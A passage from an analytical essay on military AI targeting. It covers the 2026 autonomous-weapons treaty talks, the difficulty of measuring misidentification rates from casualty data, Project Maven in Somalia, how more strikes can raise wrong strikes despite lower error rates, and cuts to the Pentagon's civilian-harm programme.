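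Earlier versions of the group's text would have limited autonomous weapons to targeting objects that are military by nature. The draft report for the September session no longer included that limit. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked the group to restore it and to add a ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The ICRC still supported the draft as a basis for treaty negotiations, partly because the draft prohibited using autonomous weapons where their effects could not be anticipated and limited as the law requires.

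The missing limit would have excluded the hardest cases, such as buses and apartment blocks that are military objectives only while soldiers use them. It would not have excluded Sari's version of the SPICE-250, because howitzers and air-defence systems are military by nature. It also would not have solved the problems of the wrecks, the captured guns and the crews who had surrendered.

Support for negotiations was broad. In August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign for a treaty, counted more than 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the group's text. In September, 128 countries agreed on a text defining these weapons, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Løvold describes the report they adopted as heavily watered down.

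At the review conference in November, a clear majority initially backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so one state can block a decision. At about 2 a.m. on the final night, the draft still included the word "negotiate" and a reference to "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and by 3.30 a.m. the draft said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the reference.

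The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026) presents the outcome as a step towards an agreement, but Løvold argues that the process lets Russia or the United States veto any binding rules. The decision keeps the talks going but commits nobody to a treaty. For now, states that use these weapons must apply the general law of war, and they still disagree about whether people can complete the required checks before launch.

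## How often the wrong target is struck

Supporters of AI in targeting usually argue that it will make fewer mistakes than people make alone, whether a person or a weapon makes the final identification. Testing that claim requires knowing how many strikes there were, how many hit a wrong target, and which strikes used AI. No armed force appears to publish all three.

### Why nobody has a reliable error rate

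Armed forces rarely disclose which strikes used AI. Project Maven's recognition software reached American forces in Iraq and Syria in December 2017, but the number of strikes it assisted there is still classified, according to Shabibi.

Civilian deaths are also hard to count. In spring 2025, American forces carried out more than 1,000 strikes on the Houthi movement in Yemen over seven weeks. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) reports that the Pentagon accepted in its annual casualty report that it had killed 153 civilians in three incidents, while Airwars counted at least 224 killed in at least 30 incidents. The Yemen Data Project counted at least 238, according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026).

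The Pentagon and Airwars disagree more about which incidents to include than about how many people died in each. For an attack on the port of Ras Isa, the Pentagon accepted 80 deaths and Airwars counted at least 84. For a strike on a home in Sanaa, the Pentagon counted five and Airwars three or four. The choice of incidents can change the rate tenfold, since three harmful incidents in 1,000 strikes is 0.3% and 30 is 3%. The official rate may rise, because another 15 attacks were still under review in August 2026.

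A misidentified person may also enter the records as a fighter. If a drone crew mistakes a farmer for an insurgent and nobody complains, the command records one dead insurgent and a successful strike. Disputes over who was a civilian can greatly change the figures. After an attack at Baghuz in Syria in 2019, US Central Command reported 16 fighters and four civilians killed. It did not classify another 60 confirmed dead as civilians, partly because women and children in Islamic State sometimes took up arms (Hathaway and Khan, 2024, *“Mistakes” in War*). The civilian share of the 80 dead was therefore between 5% and 80%, depending on how many of those 60 were civilians.

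Even less official information is available about recent wars. In May 2026 the head of Central Command told senators that the 13,629 munitions used against Iran had led to one active civilian-casualty investigation. By July, Airwars had recorded hundreds of incidents in Iran.

### Wrong targets and bystanders

A count of dead civilians does not measure how often attackers misidentify targets. In *Leveraging AI to Mitigate Civilian Harm*, Lewis and Ilachinski (2022) distinguish misidentification, where the attacker mistakes civilians for a military target, from collateral damage, where the target is valid but people nearby are hurt. They wrote the study for CNA, an American research organisation that has analysed about 2,000 incidents of civilian harm.

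Suppose an aircraft bombs a house that its crew believes is an enemy command post. If only a family lives there, the attacker has misidentified the target. If it is a command post and the attacking commander knew about a family next door, the family's deaths were expected harm, which the commander should have weighed against the military advantage. Or the attacker may have identified the command post correctly but failed to notice people sheltering in the basement.

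Lewis and Ilachinski reviewed harm caused by attacks and found that the attackers had not anticipated most of it. Some of it resulted from misidentification, and some involved bystanders nobody had seen.

Misidentification takes two forms. In a misperception, the attacker misreads people's appearance or behavior. In a misassociation, the attacker applies correct information about a real target to someone else, as when a crew loses track of one truck and follows another.

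### Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria

In Afghanistan, the American military at first assumed that civilian deaths were mostly collateral damage. Its efforts to reduce them between 2006 and 2008 failed, and the number of incidents kept rising. When CNA's analysts studied the incidents, they found that misidentification had caused about half of them.

Hathaway and Khan examined more than 1,300 military assessments of reported civilian harm from air strikes in Iraq and Syria, which Khan had obtained by suing the Pentagon. The military had judged just over 200 of the reports credible, meaning it thought a civilian casualty was more likely than not.

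Misidentification was involved in 4% of the credible cases, or about eight or nine. But when the New York Times compared the files with reporting on the ground, it found that misidentification was a major factor in 17% of incidents at the places it visited. Those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries there.

| Evidence | Period | Sample | Misidentification |
|---|---|---|---|
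| CNA's work on Afghanistan | Systematic tracking began in late 2008 | Part of a collection of about 2,000 incidents from several wars | About half of incidents |
| Pentagon files, Iraq and Syria | September 2014 to January 2018 | Just over 200 credible cases | 4% of cases |
| Reporting on the ground, Iraq and Syria | The same campaign | Sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others | 17% of incidents |

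The last two rows cover the same campaign, so much of the difference between them probably comes from how investigators established the facts. The military relied heavily on aerial video and sometimes left units to investigate themselves, while reporters could interview survivors and check death certificates. The military's files recorded dead or injured children in 27% of credible incidents, but the reporters found them in 62% of the incidents they examined. However, the reporters' sample is small, and deadlier incidents may have been easier to locate.

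CNA's work in Afghanistan covered ground operations and checkpoints as well as air strikes, and soldiers at a checkpoint may have seconds to decide whether an approaching driver is an attacker. The files from Iraq and Syria concern only air strikes, many of them on buildings in cities, where the greater danger is that residents go unseen. CNA's analysts could also combine operational records with outside reports, so they relied less on the attacker's first account.

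Even when the record of a strike is complete, people can disagree about whether the target was wrong. In November 2016, an American task force watching a walled compound north of Raqqa mistook white bags there for ammonium nitrate, which is used in explosives. It hit a truck leaving the compound, saw what looked like further explosions, took them as proof of explosives, and got approval to strike three buildings. Analysts later concluded that there had been no further explosions and that the compound was probably a cotton gin. The task force maintained that the gin was still a legitimate target because Islamic State earned money from cotton. An analyst who accepts that argument could leave the case out of the misidentification figures.

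These percentages are shares of the incidents in which civilians were harmed, not of all strikes. If 10,000 strikes cause 200 such incidents and half involve misidentification, at least 1% of the strikes hit the wrong target. If they cause 1,000 incidents and half involve misidentification, at least 5% do. The true rate would be higher in both cases, because the sample excludes mistaken strikes that hurt nobody, such as one that destroys an empty house.

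### Somalia before and after Maven

Maven also reached American forces in Somalia in December 2017. Shabibi's *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026) uses Airwars' records to compare the two years before Maven's arrival with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures. The rates per strike below are calculated from those figures.

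| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged American strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes that reportedly killed or injured civilians | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. If each strike had remained as deadly as before, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, 35 more than in the first period. The other 19 deaths came from the rise in deaths per strike.

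That second part is weaker evidence than it looks. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31, so chance alone could produce a difference of that size. The death counts are also minimums, and Airwars includes alleged strikes as well as those the United States has admitted.

Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump designated part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities". Strikes there had previously required near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration loosened those rules and let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes. The military also used private contractors more.

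Looser rules could produce the same pattern without any software. Suppose a command has 100 possible targets. It is 95% likely to be right about each of 40 targets and 80% likely to be right about each of the other 60. Under a strict rule it attacks only the 40, and about two of those attacks hit a wrong target. Under a looser rule it attacks all 100, and about 14 attacks hit a wrong target. The looser rule leads to two and a half times as many strikes and raises the error rate from 5% to 14%.

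If the command had also introduced software that prevented four of those 14 mistakes, its records would still show a rise from two wrong strikes to ten, and an outsider might blame the software. The software might instead have added errors of its own. Measuring Maven's effect would require comparing strikes made under the same rules with and without it, and the Pentagon has not released the information needed.

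Shabibi writes that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate, but the figures do not establish that it increased harm either. Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that so little information is public that it is almost impossible to draw significant conclusions. Palantir replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians, but the published summary of its reply includes no figures.

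Later data from Somalia might have helped, because the software has changed greatly since 2017, but US Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. The United States carried out 124 strikes in Somalia that year, after Trump had loosened the rules again, according to DeCamp's *US Africa Command Says It Has Launched 68 Airstrikes in Somalia* (2026). DeCamp's *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (2026) reports at least 104 more in 2026 by the end of November.

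### A lower error rate can mean more mistakes

Albergotti compares military AI to self-driving cars, which have some terrible accidents but fewer fatal ones overall than human drivers. The comparison assumes that the number of strikes stays about the same. A self-driving car usually makes a trip that someone would have made anyway, but software that finds more targets can lead to strikes that would not otherwise have happened. Albergotti accepts that automation could produce deadly errors at scale, which is one of Crootof's main concerns.

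The number of wrong strikes is the number of strikes multiplied by the error rate:

wrong strikes = N × e

A new system therefore causes more wrong strikes whenever the number of strikes grows by a larger factor than the error rate falls:

N(new) ÷ N(old) > e(old) ÷ e(new)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that an air force makes 1,000 strikes a month and 5% hit the wrong target. New software lowers the error rate to 3%.

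| Strikes | Error rate | Wrong targets | Right targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 5% | 50 | 950 |
| 1,000 | 3% | 30 | 970 |
| 1,667 | 3% | 50 | 1,617 |
| 2,500 | 3% | 75 | 2,425 |

In the last row, the air force can truthfully report that its strikes are more accurate than ever, even though it hits 25 more wrong targets a month. In Somalia, strikes rose to 2.4 times their earlier number, so deaths per strike would have had to fall by 58% to keep the number of deaths at 25.

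The error rate may not stay at 3% as the air force attacks more targets, because it will probably strike the clearest ones first and then move on to those with weaker evidence. If the error rate is 2% for the first 1,000 strikes and 6% for the next 1,500, there will be 110 wrong strikes. The average error rate is then 4.4%, still lower than the original 5%, but the number of wrong strikes has more than doubled.

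A supporter of AI could answer that the extra strikes might shorten the war or replace something worse, such as shelling a whole neighbourhood, and that could be true of a particular campaign. If a war involved 12,000 strikes in total at either pace, the lower error rate would reduce wrong strikes from 600 to 360. Whether faster targeting ends a war sooner or only lengthens the target list is an empirical question that cannot be settled by testing recognition software.

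Better target recognition prevents only some civilian deaths. Eliminating every misidentification would prevent 4% of incidents that harm civilians according to the Pentagon's files on Iraq and Syria, 17% according to the reporting on the ground, and about half in a war like Afghanistan. At the places reporters visited in Iraq and Syria, failure to detect civilians was a factor in 37% of the credible cases, and those cases accounted for nearly three-quarters of the deaths and injuries. In a similar campaign, software that finds people near a target might therefore save more lives than software that recognises the target.

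Lewis and Ilachinski suggest using software to warn a crew that somebody has walked into the target area, that a car has parked beside a building since the damage estimate, or that the vehicle on the screen is no longer the one the crew was following. Software could also look for a red cross or red crescent that an operator has missed, and Australian forces have already tested this in the field. These tools would not reliably detect a family inside a house.

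### The American programme to reduce civilian harm

Armed forces have reduced such mistakes without AI. After 2009, commanders in Afghanistan changed their guidance on air strikes and checkpoints. They encouraged "tactical patience", which meant taking time to verify a target when the situation allowed it. In one case, a helicopter crew saw two figures digging in a road and suspected they were planting a bomb. The crew looked from another angle, saw that the figures were children, and did not fire.

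Lewis and Ilachinski report that civilian harm fell by 20% within a year, and that the rate per operation also fell where analysts could measure it. According to a report co-written by Rachel Reid, the international force's share of civilian deaths fell from 39% in 2008 to 9% in 2012. That share would also fall if insurgents killed more civilians, so it overstates the improvement if their violence was rising.

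In August 2022, the Pentagon adopted a department-wide plan with 11 objectives and 133 actions. According to Allam (2026), in *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties*, the plan called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of risks before an attack. ProPublica reports that specialists in preventing harm were to work inside targeting teams. The plan also provided for red teams, staff who independently challenge a plan, partly to catch mistaken identifications. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would support commands around the world, and a database would hold standardised records of civilian harm.

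The programme had problems before it was cut. The DoD Inspector General (2026) reports that offices struggled to hire qualified people and that the steering committee did not assign responsibility for each action until December 2024. By February 2025, seven objectives were mostly complete and four were partly complete.

That month, the acting head of policy and the Army secretary proposed eliminating or greatly reducing the centre. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but the Army stopped paying for red-team instructors and for the database, which was due to enter use in October 2025. The centre's staff fell from 40 in January 2025 to nine by the end of the year, according to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026).

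Federal law still requires the Pentagon to have a civilian-casualty policy and run the centre. The inspector general warned that the Pentagon might be failing to comply with that policy. The Pentagon's policy chief said reviews were under way but rejected the recommendation for a compliance plan. The Joint Staff said the department was still meeting its legal duties but gave the inspector general no new evidence. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that the Pentagon might restore part of the programme.

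Current and former officials told Allam that the programme would almost certainly have reduced harm over the past year. The Afghan experience makes that plausible, but nobody can measure the effect of the cuts from casualty totals alone because, as in Somalia, other things changed at the same time. The administration lowered the level of approval needed for lethal force and broadened the categories of target, and the country fought larger campaigns.

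The remaining staff now use AI for some of the work. In an Army exercise, an AI assistant cut the time needed to produce assessments of the civilian environment by 97%. A defence official said a related tool built on Maven gave civilians better protection. In its account of the exercise, The Intercept did not report how many schools or clinics the assistant found or missed.

### What armed forces would have to publish

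To compare strikes with and without AI, investigators would need a record of every strike, including those that nobody complained about. Each record would have to include:

- what the software did, such as proposing the target or only displaying a map, and which version staff used
- the rules in force, who approved the strike and how long the review took
- what the attacker believed the target was, and what investigators later found there
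- the number of dead fighters, dead civilians and dead people of unknown status, counted separately

An outside team would also need to examine a random sample of strikes without complaints. Suppose civilians report harm from 10 of 1,000 strikes. If investigators examine 100 of the other 990 and find that three hit a wrong target, about 30 of the 990 probably did. That estimate would be rough because it rests on only three cases.

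The comparison would need about 1,500 strikes in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the error rate from 5% to 3% with the usual statistical test. Investigators would also have to compare similar targets under similar rules, because commands may use AI more for moving vehicles than for fixed buildings. They would have to report the total number of strikes with the error rate, so that readers could see whether the number of wrong strikes had also fallen.

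Armed forces have good reason to keep some of this secret, because a list of what the software recognises would help an enemy deceive it. But an inspector with access to the classified records could publish the totals without identifying individual sources or describing how the software works. The Pentagon would first have to collect those records in a consistent form. In 2025 it stopped funding a database that was meant to do part of this.
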